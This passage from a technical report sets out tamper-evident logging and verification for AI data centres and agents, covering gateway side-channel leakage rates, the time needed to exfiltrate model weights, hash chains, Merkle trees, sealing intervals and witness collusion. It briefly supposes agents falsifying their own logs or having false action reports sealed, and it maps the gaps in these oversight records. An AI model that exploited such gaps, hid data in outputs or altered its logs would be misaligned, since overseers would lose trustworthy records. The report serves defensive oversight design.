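The gateway limits hidden communication but does not stop it completely. The largest remaining leak is in the wording of the model's answers, which the gateway has to let through. Cankaya and colleagues derive their worst case of about 40 megabits per second from a leak of 0.1 bits per token, on 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens per second:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

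This assumes that every chip is busy serving users and that the operator controls all the answers. Without re-execution, the theoretical maximum would be about 17 bits per token. Re-execution still leaves 0.1 bits because the check tolerates small differences between two runs of the same model. Requiring an exact match could reduce this further, but only if the operator has recorded the necessary details, such as the random starting values, from the beginning.

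Traffic into the data centre is less restricted. Users can write almost anything in a prompt, and the gateway does not rewrite their text, so someone could send hidden instructions this way. A device that rephrased prompts might prevent this, but it could also make the answers worse, so Cankaya and colleagues leave the question to later research.

All of these estimates assume that data can enter and leave only through the gateway. If the operator has a second connection, the hashes may be accurate but cover only part of the traffic. The site therefore also needs guards, cameras, inspections and equipment that blocks or detects unauthorised signals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researches the dangers of advanced AI, examines whether such protection is realistic in *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026). The paper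 concludes that a guarded facility could probably limit hidden communication to a few kilobits per second for less than 1% of the cluster's cost. At five kilobits per second, copying a 70-gigabyte model would take more than three years.

That conclusion is an informed estimate from a three-week literature survey rather than a test result. It also assumes that the operator will not risk being caught. If it is roughly right, the protected walls would leak thousands of times less than the gateway's worst case of 40 megabits per second. Making the answers exactly repeatable would then improve security more than tightening the walls further.

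Nobody has yet validated the complete gateway in practice. A Python simulation by Cankaya and colleagues handled about 39 megabits per second, whereas a cluster of 100,000 chips could send out some 40 gigabytes per second, about 8,000 times as much. Specialised hardware is much faster, and most of the parts have been used before. The German stock exchange uses dozens of reprogrammable network devices to record and timestamp trades, including some by traders with a reason to hide what they do. Engineers have also built header-cleaning devices that handle 100 gigabits per second. These examples make the speed plausible but do not show that the parts will work together against a hostile state. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, and they call for specialists to attack the design before anyone relies on it.

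### Storing a year of records

The operator has to preserve the original data byte for byte. For a chatbot, this includes the wrapper around each token, which typically contains an identifier, a time and the name of the model.

Cankaya and colleagues calculate the storage needed for records from 100,000 Nvidia Hopper chips under deliberately wasteful assumptions. Each token travels in its own packet with a wrapper of about 200 bytes, and each packet has its own 32-byte hash. A petabyte (PB) is a million gigabytes.

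- 100,000 chips × 2,000 tokens per second = 200 million tokens per second
- 200 million × 31.5 million seconds in a year = 6.3 × 10¹⁵ tokens, and as many packets
- 6.3 × 10¹⁵ × 32 bytes = about 200 PB of hashes per year
- 6.3 × 10¹⁵ × 200 bytes = about 1,260 PB of original data per year
- 1,260 PB ÷ 28 terabytes per disk = 45,000 disks, which at €500 each cost about €22.5 million

The users' prompts add little data, because the operator can store each one as a single piece of text without a wrapper for every token. The €22.5 million covers one copy of the original data on bare disks, without servers, electricity or backups, and is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The verifier's hashes would need about 7,000 more disks, costing some €3.6 million.

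The volume could be much smaller. Nearly all of the 1,260 PB consists of wrappers that repeat the same information. If the operator can rebuild them by a fixed rule, it needs to keep only the tokens and the few details that vary. A number that identifies one token out of 200,000 takes 18 bits, so a year of the tokens alone would occupy about 14 PB. Sending several tokens per packet and compressing the data would also reduce the volume.

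Cankaya expects that operators could technically keep user traffic, training data and some intermediate versions of models indefinitely, but no operator could store all the traffic between chips. Re-creating it later might not give exactly the same bits, and then the hash would be useless. The taps could store small samples themselves, but they would then hold confidential data and need more protection than a device that sends out only hashes.

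### How much traffic to put behind one hash

Grouping packets reduces the number of hashes, but each hash takes more work to check because the verifier's cluster has to reproduce the whole group. The table applies this to the cluster of 100,000 chips, with one token per packet.

| Traffic behind one hash | Hashes stored per year | Tokens to reproduce for one check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 packet | 200 PB | 1 |
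| 150 packets | 1.3 PB | 150 |
| 1 second | 1 gigabyte | 200 million |
| 30 days | under 1 kilobyte | 520 trillion |

To check the traffic, 100 chips of the same speed would need about 17 minutes to reproduce one second of it and 82 years to reproduce 30 days. Groups of a hundred or a few hundred packets seem like a sensible compromise because they reduce the verifier's storage to a few dozen disks and keep each check small. Larger groups save little more money, and the operator has to submit more unrelated customer data for each check. Losing one packet also does more damage in a larger group, because nobody can check the rest of the group without it.

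The device hashes a group once it is full, so grouping can also lengthen the sealing interval. The added delay is negligible on a busy link, where 200 million packets per second fill a group of 150 in less than a millionth of a second. The last packets on a quiet link might go unhashed for much longer, so the rules should set a time limit after which the device hashes an incomplete group.

The group must not be too small either, because a verifier can guess a very short message from its hash. Each extra token multiplies the number of possible messages by up to 200,000, so adding hardware only slightly increases the length that can be guessed. According to Cankaya and colleagues, one specialised chip could search every sequence of up to 3.9 tokens in a month, and 1,000 chips could search up to 4.5.

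The recommended minimum of ten tokens is more than enough to protect ordinary text from guessing. If each token has 1,000 plausible values, ten tokens allow 10³⁰ combinations, and one chip would need roughly 160 million years to try them all. But length protects a message only if its content is hard to predict. A chatbot may use the same sentence whenever it refuses a request, and a verifier that knows the sentence can test for it with a single hash, however long it is. Grouping packets from many customers is therefore safer than lengthening each packet, because the verifier would have to guess all the answers in the group at once.

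Wrappers that contain an exact time or a random identifier also make guessing harder. But the verifier cannot confirm these values by re-running the model, so an operator could hide data in them. The rules would have to limit them, which would leave grouping as the main protection against guessing.

### Privacy while the records wait

Even if storage is cheap, an operator may have good reasons not to keep everything. Prompts can contain medical details, business secrets or classified information. Some AI companies offer customers a "zero data retention" option, which conflicts directly with a duty to keep prompts for a later check. Baker and colleagues discuss five ways to reduce the problem, which an agreement could combine:

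- Exempt customers with small amounts of data. They would simply state that their use complied with the rules.
- Let customers keep their own records and submit them on request. This suits large organisations best.
- Keep the data only briefly, perhaps for days, especially if the checks have found no discrepancies.
- Store the data in encrypted form in a guarded data centre, or in the customer's own country.
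- Keep only a small random sample, chosen so that the operator cannot influence the selection.

An exemption for small customers protects many people at once but makes the check less precise. An operator would need a great many accomplices to pass off a large secret project as the work of small customers, and the verifier could confirm the identities of a few customers chosen at random. But a small customer may not notice if the operator answers with a model that needs less computing power than the one it declared, and the operator could then use the saved computing power for something else.

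Sampling is attractive because it would let the operator delete most customers' data quickly. In the more practical version, the operator sends the verifier hashes of all its records, and the verifier chooses some at random without seeing the contents. The operator keeps the originals of those records and may delete the rest. The verifier should choose only after receiving the hashes, because an operator that knew the choice in advance could behave properly for the selected records alone.

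Encryption and local storage reduce the risk of theft without losing any evidence, so they make sense in almost any scheme. They do not satisfy a customer who wants the data deleted, though. An operator can make an encrypted record unreadable by destroying its key, but only if nobody can compute that key again. In the agent log of Bindschaedler and colleagues, anyone with the batch key can recompute an entry's key, so the operator has to destroy or replace the batch key as well, after re-encrypting any other entries it wants to keep. Whether destroying a key counts as erasure under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, depends on the circumstances.

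The hash also remains after the message is deleted. If the message was short or predictable, someone who holds the hash can test guesses about what it said. Protection against guessing therefore has to last as long as the verifier keeps the hashes, which may be much longer than the operator keeps the data.

### Retention periods

*Article 19* of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to keep the automatic logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws, particularly on data protection, may set a different period. The appliedAI Institute explains that Article 26(6) places a similar duty on organisations that use such systems, also with a six-month minimum.

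These duties do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. For systems in the sensitive areas listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, they now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, they begin on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The Act requires automatic logging but not hashes or any other cryptographic protection, so a company could keep its logs for the full six months in a form it can edit.

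Six months may also be too short for the check. The retention period has to be longer than the verification delay, or the operator may delete the evidence before the verifier asks for it. If an auditor comes once a year and the operator deletes each record after six months, about half of the year's records will be gone when the auditor arrives, even though the operator followed the retention rule.

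The retention period also has to leave time for the check. If the verifier may select a record up to 30 days after sealing, the operator has ten days to deliver it, and re-execution and any dispute can take another 20 days, then the operator needs to keep every record for at least 60 days. It needs to keep everything else the check requires for at least as long, including the encryption keys, the index of hashes, the software and the exact version of the model. An operator that keeps its prompts for a year but deletes the old model after a month has an effective retention period of one month.

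Disk prices hardly affect the choice of how long to keep records. With the wasteful format above, keeping them for 60 days would require about €3.7 million worth of disks, and keeping them for a full year would require €22.5 million worth. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data adds 0.01% or less to the cost of running the model. Privacy is a stronger reason to delete records early, and the main reason to wait is to recheck old records with better tools.

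An agreement can partly satisfy both by setting two periods. The operator would keep all records for a short time while the verifier selects a sample, and would then keep only the sample until the verifier released it. If the first period is a week, the verifier has to select the sample within that week but can take months to examine it. After the first period, the verifier can no longer go back to the records it did not select, so if a whistleblower reports a violation after half a year, the sample may contain nothing about it. Keeping all records for a long period makes more sense where violations are likely to be discovered late, and a short period makes more sense where the data are highly sensitive and the verifier can select promptly.

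## Sealing records so that later changes show

With a separate hash for each record, a verifier could detect later changes but would have to receive and store millions of hashes. Designers therefore link the hashes so that one short value is enough to detect a change to any entry in the log or to the order of the entries.

### A chain of four records

In a hash chain, the software hashes each new record together with the previous hash:

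h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

Here r(i) is the record with number i, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and h(i) is the new link in the chain. The chain starts from an agreed value h(0), usually all zeros. Suppose an agent writes four records, and a manager later changes "none" to "yes" in the second.

| Record | Content | Link | Link recalculated after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| r(1) | 14:00, agent reads a support ticket | h(1) = H(h(0), r(1)) | same |
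| r(2) | 14:01, agent proposes deleting a database; human approval: none | h(2) = H(h(1), r(2)) | different |
| r(3) | 14:02, agent deletes the database | h(3) = H(h(2), r(3)) | different |
| r(4) | 14:05, agent e-mails a report | h(4) = H(h(3), r(4)) | different |

If the manager edits only the record, anyone who recalculates h(2) will get a value that differs from the stored one. The manager can replace the stored h(2), but then h(3) no longer matches, because the software calculated it from the old h(2). Replacing h(3) causes the same mismatch in h(4). Once the manager has replaced h(4) too, the log is consistent again, but it ends in a different value. An auditor who received the original h(4) at 14:06 needs only that one value to detect the edit.

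Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, proves that nobody can find two different logs with the same final value without breaking the hash function, so looking for a cleverer edit would not help the manager. The proof works backwards from the end of two different logs that share the same h(4). If the inputs to h(4) differ, someone has found two inputs with the same hash, which should be infeasible. If the inputs are the same, both logs have the same r(4) and h(3), and the comparison moves back one step. Since the logs differ somewhere, the comparison must eventually reach two different inputs with the same hash, unless one log is longer and the comparison reaches the start of the shorter one first. In that case, someone must have found a record whose link equals the agreed starting value, which is also infeasible.

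### Missing ends and complete rewrites

A chain does not reveal an edited or deleted last entry, because no later link depends on it. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by editing and deleting entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000, including the last two. The chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, failing only at the final entry. It also exposed every swap of entries.

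A chain also doesn't protect against a complete rewrite. Anyone who controls every copy of the log and its links can write four new records, calculate new links and present a valid chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues created ten forked logs, each of which matched the original up to some point and then diverged from it. Checking the chain alone exposed none of the forks, but comparing them with values that the original recorder had already published elsewhere exposed all ten.

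A chain therefore counts as sealed only once an outsider holds a recent link, which covers every record before it.

### Keys that change with every entry

Some machines can contact an outsider only now and then. In the late 1990s, Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, designed a log for such machines, for example an electronic wallet that occasionally connects to a bank. Each entry carries a message authentication code, a kind of hash that only someone with a secret key can calculate. The key changes after every entry:

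1. The machine and a trusted computer start with the same secret key, A(1).
2. The machine adds an entry to its hash chain and uses the current key to calculate an authentication code for the new link.
3. It hashes the current key to get the next one: A(i+1) = H(A(i)).
4. It erases the old key and keeps no copy.

If an intruder takes over the machine after the third entry, the machine holds A(4), so the intruder can write a false fourth entry and any number of later ones. Altering the second entry without detection would require A(2), which the intruder can't recover because the hash function can't be run backwards. The trusted computer still has A(1), from which it can calculate every later key and check every code. The newest entry is slightly more exposed than the rest, because an intruder who arrives just before step 4 also gets the key that protects it.

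The machine also encrypts each entry with a key derived from A(i), so the intruder cannot read the earlier entries either. The trusted computer can give an auditor the decryption keys for selected entries without letting the auditor forge those entries.

Schneier and Kelsey point out that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion, which can only be prevented by write-once storage or a paper printout. Their scheme reveals a gap in the log the next time the machine contacts the trusted computer, because the intruder cannot produce valid entries to fill it. The end of the log is harder to protect. According to *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019), an intruder can remove the last entries without detection despite evolving keys, then crash the machine so that the loss looks accidental.

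In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, a properly closed log ends with a special final entry. A log without one is suspicious, but this is weak evidence of tampering because a crash can also leave the entry missing. A later system, SLiC, encrypts the entries and stores them in shuffled order, which makes it harder for an intruder to pick out the most recent ones.

Evolving keys also work only if the machine was trustworthy when the log began. A dishonest operator could keep a copy of A(1), calculate every later key and rewrite the log. The trusted computer could forge entries too, since it holds the same key, so the codes could not prove which of the two wrote a disputed entry. The method is therefore useful to a company that wants to protect its logs from an intruder or a misbehaving agent. A state checking a rival would gain little from it unless the keys were kept in hardware that the operator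 could not open.

### Merkle trees

Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assume that whoever runs the log may be dishonest from the first entry. Auditors therefore have to keep demanding proof that old entries are still there. With a hash chain, these proofs are very long, because the operator has to supply the data for every link between the old record and the latest one. In a log of 80 million events, the proof for one randomly chosen event takes an average of 40 million hashes, or about 800 megabytes.

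A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. With eight records, the software first hashes each record, giving m(1) to m(8). It then hashes these values in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one value is left:

- m(1–2), m(3–4), m(5–6) and m(7–8) each cover two records
- m(1–4) and m(5–8) each cover four
- m(1–8), the root, covers all eight

The verifier holds only the root. To prove that record 3 is in the log, the operator sends the record and three hashes: m(4), m(1–2) and m(5–8). The verifier then makes four calculations:

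1. m(3) = H(record 3)
2. m(3–4) = H(m(3), m(4))
3. m(1–4) = H(m(1–2), m(3–4))
4. m(1–8) = H(m(1–4), m(5–8))

If the result equals the sealed root, record 3 was in the log at that position with exactly that content. The operator does not have to show any of the other seven records.

When the log grows, it gets a new root, and the verifier needs to know whether the new log still contains the old one. Suppose the verifier received a root when the log had six records. That root was H(m(1–4), m(5–6)). The operator now presents a root for eight records and sends m(1–4), m(5–6) and m(7–8) as proof. The verifier recalculates the old root from the first two values and the new root from all three:

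H(m(1–4), H(m(5–6), m(7–8)))

If both roots match, the first six records are the same in both logs, and the verifier can discard the old root. If the operator had changed record 2 in the meantime, m(1–4) would be different, and no set of hashes could reproduce both roots. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) works through a less regular case, in which a log grows from 7 to 13 records and the proof takes six hashes.

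Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof that a record is in the log. A log of 80 million records, which is between 2²⁶ and 2²⁷, needs 27 hashes, or 864 bytes at 32 bytes each. Crosby and Wallach's prototype produced a larger proof, of about 3,100 bytes. One reason is that their proofs also trace a path to the newest event, which can double the number of hashes to 54. Their figure of 800 megabytes for the chain implies 20-byte hashes, so 54 of them would take up 1,080 bytes. The rest is presumably the event itself and the labels that the prototype stores for searching. The chain's proof is still more than 250,000 times as long as the prototype's.

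If the software labels every record of a human approval, and every hash above such a record in the tree, an auditor can ask for all the approvals and receive proof that the list is complete. The labels are part of what the software hashes, so the operator cannot remove them later. A similar label could let an operator delete old records under an agreed rule and prove that it had deleted nothing else, which would help where the law requires both retention and deletion. Both proofs depend on the records being labeled correctly at the start, and an agent that labels its own actions could hide one by leaving off the label.

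A hash tree also offers no protection if nobody checks it. Crosby and Wallach stress that an operator that knows nobody will ever check a particular root can tamper with the records under it without being caught. Every root therefore needs some chance of being checked.

### Choosing the sealing interval

Sealing each record individually leaves almost nothing exposed, but it takes more work. On one processor core, Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events per second when it signed a new value for each event, and 10,500 when the signing was moved elsewhere. An operator that seals records in batches needs only one signature and one message to the outsider per batch.

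A longer sealing interval leaves more events open to undetected changes. If a system records 50 events per second and seals them every ten seconds, up to 500 events are exposed at any time. An intruder who arrives at a random moment will find about 250 unsealed events on average. Someone who knows the schedule can act immediately after a seal and have almost ten seconds to alter the log entry for that action.

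The rule can combine a time limit with a size limit, as with the gateway's packet groups. For example, the system could seal its records after ten seconds or 100 events, whichever comes first. At 50 events per second, it would seal every two seconds and expose at most 100 events.

Bindschaedler and colleagues calculated the cost of having the recorder post each sealed value to an inexpensive public blockchain at different batch sizes, assuming one event per second.

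| Events per batch | Longest exposure | Cost for 100,000 events |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $0.23 |

Network fees fluctuate, so these are estimates. Still, few companies would have a good financial reason to leave an agent's actions exposed for 17 minutes to save about $23 per 100,000 events.

Schneier and Kelsey treat the interval as a "knob" that a designer sets according to how often the machine is likely to be taken over. If they expected a takeover once a minute, they would send entries out at least once or twice a minute. For AI logs, the adversary's speed also matters. A manager may need an hour to decide to falsify an approval, but an agent with access to its own log could do it in a fraction of a second, well within a ten-second interval.

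Evolving keys can reduce the exposure between seals by preventing an intruder from rewriting unsealed entries, although the intruder can still delete the latest ones. They do not restrain a dishonest operator, so a verifier who distrusts the operator should insist on a short interval between seals.

The interval between seals can also be longer than planned. In the system of Bindschaedler and colleagues, the agent keeps working when the blockchain is unavailable, and unsealed entries accumulate until the connection returns. An operator could also delay sealing deliberately, so someone has to check that the seals arrive on time. For dangerous actions, a stricter rule would make the agent wait until the outsider has confirmed the seal. This would protect the record of the decision, but the agent could not take these actions, even urgent ones, while the connection is down.

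### Changes before the entry is protected

*Logging to the Danger Zone* (Paccagnella et al., 2020) showed that intruders can tamper with operating-system logs in the short time before the software hashes an entry. The system first places each event in a temporary buffer, where it can remain for a few hundred milliseconds, but earlier designs assumed that an event enters the protected log the moment it happens. An intruder with full administrative rights can remove the traces of the break-in during that time. The hashes will still match afterwards, because they cover only the entries that were left.

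The remedy is to protect each event as it occurs. Paccagnella and colleagues built KennyLoggings, which does this in the core of the Linux operating system and slows log-heavy programs by 8–11%. According to *Faster Yet Safer*, by Hoang, Wu and Yuan, the attack defeated every other secure logging system at the time. Hoang and colleagues have since built a faster version of the remedy.

These systems still have practical weaknesses. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) reports that changes to the core of an operating system can cause crashes and are hard to maintain across updates. It also reports that tamper-evident loggers often drop large numbers of entries under heavy load. Evidence is then lost even when no one has tampered with the log, and an intruder might be able to overload the logger deliberately.

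A recorder that sits between an agent and its tools can hold back a command until it has hashed the entry for the proposed action and the approval. The result does not exist until the command runs, so it can only be recorded afterward.

### Four agent-logging systems from 2026

Several systems published in 2026 apply these methods to AI agents. They use established cryptography and differ mainly in what they seal. The Agent Flight Recorder of Bindschaedler and colleagues chains individual actions and groups them into Merkle trees, usually of 100 events. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, which keeps a Merkle tree of agents' actions on the user's computer.

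*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) seals the decisions made on an agent's requests. A person or organisation signs a document that states which tools the agent may use and under what conditions. A separate program compares every request with that document and records whether it allowed the request, refused it or referred it to a person. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) instead seals an entire agent session as one signed and timestamped package.

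| System | What it seals | Measured overhead | Tests of tamper detection | Stated gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder | each action, in batches | 48 microseconds per event, against 20 for a plain log; 512 bytes, against 272 | found all edits, deletions, swaps and forks at ten positions each | actions that bypass the recorder; entries after a takeover; lost originals; delayed sealing |
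| PunkGo | each action that an agent reports | 0.7–1.3 milliseconds per action; about 400 actions per second | found one altered event in a log of five | users with full administrative rights; no outside copy of the root; unverified claims by agents |
| Mandato | each decision to allow, refer or refuse | none yet; the target is at most 5% of a typical tool's running time for 95% of automatic decisions | none yet | entries suppressed or changed before the next timestamp; harmful actions within the agent's authority |
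| NovaFabric | a whole session | intake of at most 61.6 requests per second in a test with 314 machines | rejected all three kinds of tampering tested | some kinds of event not captured; false packages signed by the key holder; no independent verifier so far |

The measured times aren't directly comparable, because PunkGo's include permission checks and saving the event to disk. But neither delay would matter much to an agent whose tools take seconds to respond. In the Agent Flight Recorder, about one event in a hundred completes a batch and can take longer, around 30 milliseconds, mostly to prepare a signed message for the blockchain.

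PunkGo has a more serious problem with long logs, because the software reads every stored hash before it produces a proof. With 10,000 entries, this took 19 milliseconds and the proof was only 448 bytes, but Zhang had to abandon a test with 100,000 entries. Better software could probably fix the problem without changing the cryptography.

Most of the tampering tests alter a finished log and rerun the checker. Passing shows that the programmers implemented the hashes correctly, but reveals little about protection against an intruder who is active while the recorder runs. The Agent Flight Recorder's tests are the most informative because they show which layer exposes which change. Adding the Merkle tree raised detection of edits and deletions from 90% to 100%, because the tree also covers the final event. However, the test log's 10,000 events divide evenly into batches of 100, so it had no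 unfinished batch. With 10,050 events, only the chain would have protected the last 50.

The systems also differ in how directly they capture what an agent did. PunkGo lets the agent carry out an action and report the result. It checks the report's format but not its truth, so an agent can have a false account sealed. The Agent Flight Recorder and Mandato sit between the agent and its tools and handle the actual requests. Mandato also records refused requests, which PunkGo does not do by default. A refused request may be the first sign that an agent is misbehaving.

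Seyedkazemi Ardebili measured how complete NovaFabric's records were. They included every expected call to a model or to a tool that used a common connection standard, but only about 65% of the kinds of evidence required across ten test scenarios.

Sealing a whole session at its end also means that if an agent works for eight hours, the record of its first action could be changed undetected for eight hours. But a session package is convenient for an auditor, and NovaFabric can remove passwords from it and attach a signed statement about the removal. In a test, it removed all 14 types of planted credentials and left nine harmless decoys untouched. A company could seal single actions in small batches as they happen and assemble a session package later.

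### Renewing old seals

Cryptographic methods become less secure over time. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* gives the example of SHA-1, which was a reasonable hash function in 1995. In 2017, researchers produced two different inputs with the same SHA-1 hash. SHA-256 has no such known weakness, but it will probably fail one day too.

Signatures may fail sooner, because a large quantum computer could break the types in common use. Kao (2025), in *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems*, considers logs that hospitals, drug companies and banks must keep for ten to thirty years. An adversary could copy such a log today, wait for a quantum computer and then forge signatures that appear to be decades old. Kao describes three ways to prepare:

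- Sign each new record twice, once with the current method and once with a method that should resist quantum computers. A forger then has to break both.
- Sign every old record again with the new method.
- Put old records into Merkle trees and sign only the roots.

Quantum-resistant signatures are much larger than current ones. Ed25519, a common current type, takes 64 bytes, while ML-DSA-65 takes 3,309 and the more conservative SLH-DSA-128s takes 7,856. SLH-DSA-128s is also slow, at about five signatures per second on one processor core, compared with 5,000 for ML-DSA-65.

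Signing each record in an archive of 10 million would take about 33 minutes and 33 gigabytes of storage with ML-DSA-65, or 23 days and 79 gigabytes with SLH-DSA-128s. If the company grouped the records into Merkle trees of 1,000, it would need only 10,000 signatures. Even SLH-DSA-128s would then take about 33 minutes and 79 megabytes, and the proof for each record would need ten hashes. Merkle trees are therefore the better choice for large archives, while double signatures suit new records.

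The company has to renew the seals before the old method fails, and somebody has to check the old seals first. Otherwise, a forged record could receive a valid new signature. Kao's method assumes that the log is still unaltered when the seals are renewed and that whoever signs it again is honest. If the operator is under suspicion, the verifier should carry out or supervise the renewal.

Replacing a hash function also requires the original data. If an operator can find two inputs with the same old hash, it could prepare two versions of a record, seal one and later show the other. Hashing the old hash again with a better function would not help, because both versions would still produce the same result. Records that the operator sealed before the weakness appeared are safer, since matching an existing hash is much harder than finding any matching pair.

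To renew a seal in the data-centre schemes, the operator and the verifier would have to bring the original data to a place they both trust, confirm the old hash and calculate the new one. They will rarely need to do this if the retention period is a year. For an agent's medical or financial records, which may have to last for decades, the operator should plan for at least one renewal and keep the originals until it is complete.

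## Keeping the sealed values out of the operator's control

A hash chain or Merkle tree proves little if the operator holds the only copy of its latest value, because the operator can then change a record and rebuild the whole log to match. PunkGo, Zhang's agent log, has this weakness.

The operator therefore has to deposit the latest value with someone else. The operator usually signs the value together with the number of records the value covers, and this signed statement is called the log's head.

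### Where to deposit a log's head

The operator can send each head straight to the verifier, as the network taps in a data centre do with their hashes. This takes no longer than a network message and reveals nothing to anyone else. The operator cannot then fool the verifier by rewriting the log, but the verifier may still have to convince a court or another government. The operator's signature shows that the head is genuine, and a signed receipt stops the verifier from denying that it received the head. If only the verifier holds the head, the protection ends when it loses its copy or agrees to ignore tampering.

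A timestamping service gives the operator evidence it can show to anyone. Under RFC 3161, an internet standard, the operator sends the service a hash. The service adds the current time, signs both and returns the result as a token. Racioppi plans to use such tokens in Mandato and later switch to "qualified" timestamps from providers that meet EU rules. EU law presumes that data under a qualified timestamp are intact, so anyone who disputes this has to prove otherwise.

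But a timestamp does not stop an operator from preparing two versions of a log. At 14:06, a company could obtain one token for a log in which a manager approved a deletion and another for a log in which nobody did. It could keep both and decide a year later which to show. Unless the service publishes what it signs, nobody else would know about the other token.

A witness is an independent organisation that tracks a log's heads. When the operator presents a new head, the witness checks a proof that the new log contains the old one, then adds its own signature. It has to store only the most recent head, so running a witness takes few resources. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes a directory of encryption keys that needs signatures from two of three witnesses, which adds less than a second to each update. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* points out that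 witnesses do not check whether the entries are true.

The operator can also submit its heads to a public append-only log that someone else runs, so that anyone can check them for conflicts. Whoever runs the public log could still delay an entry or show different logs to different readers, so this log needs witnesses too. Volume is not a problem, since an operator that submits one head per minute adds only about 526,000 short entries a year.

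The head of a large batch reveals little more than the times the operator was active and roughly how much it recorded. Names are riskier. Valsorda's directory would have exposed its users' e-mail addresses, and plain hashes would not have hidden them, because addresses are easy to guess. The directory instead uses a verifiable random function, a kind of hash that only the directory's operator can calculate but that others can check with a proof from the operator. An AI operator could protect customers' names in the same way.

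A public blockchain is an append-only log that many computers maintain together. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider it the only option that works when the parties have not agreed in advance on whom to trust. This advantage is limited because readers still have to know which blockchain account belongs to the operator. Otherwise, the operator could post different heads from two accounts. They suggest that the operator announce its account in a signed document, which readers have to obtain from a reliable source. Bindschaedler and colleagues did not test their system against a timestamping service or a public log.

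Sealing 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $6,885 on Ethereum's main chain but $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Many of these cheaper networks rely on a single server to put transactions in order. If that server fails or rejects the operator's transactions, the operator can submit them through the main chain, but more records remain unsealed in the meantime. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* recommends counting a head as deposited only once the blockchain has included it and, where this applies, the entry has become final.

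| Place | What readers have to trust | Added delay | What it reveals | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The verifier | the verifier's honesty and record-keeping | a network message | the head, to the verifier only | the verifier loses the head or colludes with the operator |
| Timestamping service | the service's key and clock | one request and reply | a hash, to the service | the operator prepares several versions; the key leaks |
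| Witnesses | enough witnesses that refuse to sign two versions | under a second in Valsorda's directory | the head and the log's size, to witnesses and readers | collusion; outages |
| Public log | the log's operator, or its witnesses | about a second in newer designs, up to 24 hours in older ones | the entry and its time, to everyone | late entries; split views; closure of the log |
| Blockchain | a network that keeps running and does not reverse old entries | seconds to many minutes, depending on the chain | the entry, its time and the account, to everyone and permanently | congestion; high fees; confusion over the account |

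The operator should save the original record before sending the head anywhere, as Valsorda advises, because outsiders cannot tell a lost original from a withheld one.

### A split view and how to expose it

Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer database. The company wants its auditor to believe that a manager approved the deletion, as its safety rules require. It also wants to blame the agent's supplier in public, so it publishes a version in which nobody approved. (The roots below are made up.)

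| | Log A, for the auditor | Log B, for the public |
|---|---|---|
| Records 1–5 | same | same |
| Record 6 | database deleted; human approval: yes | database deleted; human approval: none |
| Records 7–8 | same | same |
| Signed head | 8 records, root 7c1e… | 8 records, root e402… |

Each log passes every test on its own. But if the auditor and a customer exchange heads, they will see two different roots for a log of eight records, both signed by the company. One set of records cannot produce both roots. The auditor and customer can discover the conflict without showing each other any records.

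*Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) treats two conflicting signed heads as cryptographic proof of misbehaviour. But the heads do not show which version is true, and a hardware error can also break a log.

The comparison takes an extra step if the logs have different lengths. If the auditor's head covers eight records and the customer's covers ten, they can ask the company to prove that the longer log contains the shorter one. The company cannot do so, because record 6 differs, but it may claim that an outage kept it from responding. A customer who has downloaded all of log B can check without the company's help by calculating the root of its first eight records and comparing it with the auditor's head.

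The company could also hide the deletion by continuing to show the public an old head that covers only the first five records. That head is consistent with the auditor's, so comparing them would not reveal the deletion. Readers therefore have to check that a head is recent, and Valsorda recommends using the time on the witnesses' signatures.

### How many witnesses must collude

Auditors and customers may never exchange heads, so witnesses compare heads for them. The specification *tlog cosignature* defines a witness's signature as a statement that the witness has checked a head for consistency. Readers can refuse any head with too few of these signatures.

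Suppose the auditor and the public both require signatures from q of the same n witnesses. To maintain a split view, the company needs q signatures on log A and q on log B. An honest witness signs only one version, so the number of witnesses that have to sign both is at least:

2q − n

With ten witnesses, this gives:

| Signatures required | Witnesses that must collude | Witnesses that can be offline |
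|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 7 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

If signatures from three of the ten witnesses are enough, the company can show log A to three honest witnesses and log B to three others. If readers require all ten, the company has to corrupt every witness, but a single broken server stops the sealing. Valsorda describes a compromise in which ordinary users accept three signatures, while the people who search the log for suspicious entries periodically collect at least eight. Because three plus eight is more than ten, at least one witness would have to sign both versions.

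Valsorda's own directory requires signatures from two of its three witnesses, so one dishonest witness is enough to allow a split view. Geomys, which runs the directory, also runs one of the witnesses. In principle, it could show each of the other two a different log and sign both logs itself, without corrupting either of them. Requiring all three signatures would prevent this. The directory is a small demonstration, but an AI operator that chooses its own witnesses could create the same weakness on purpose.

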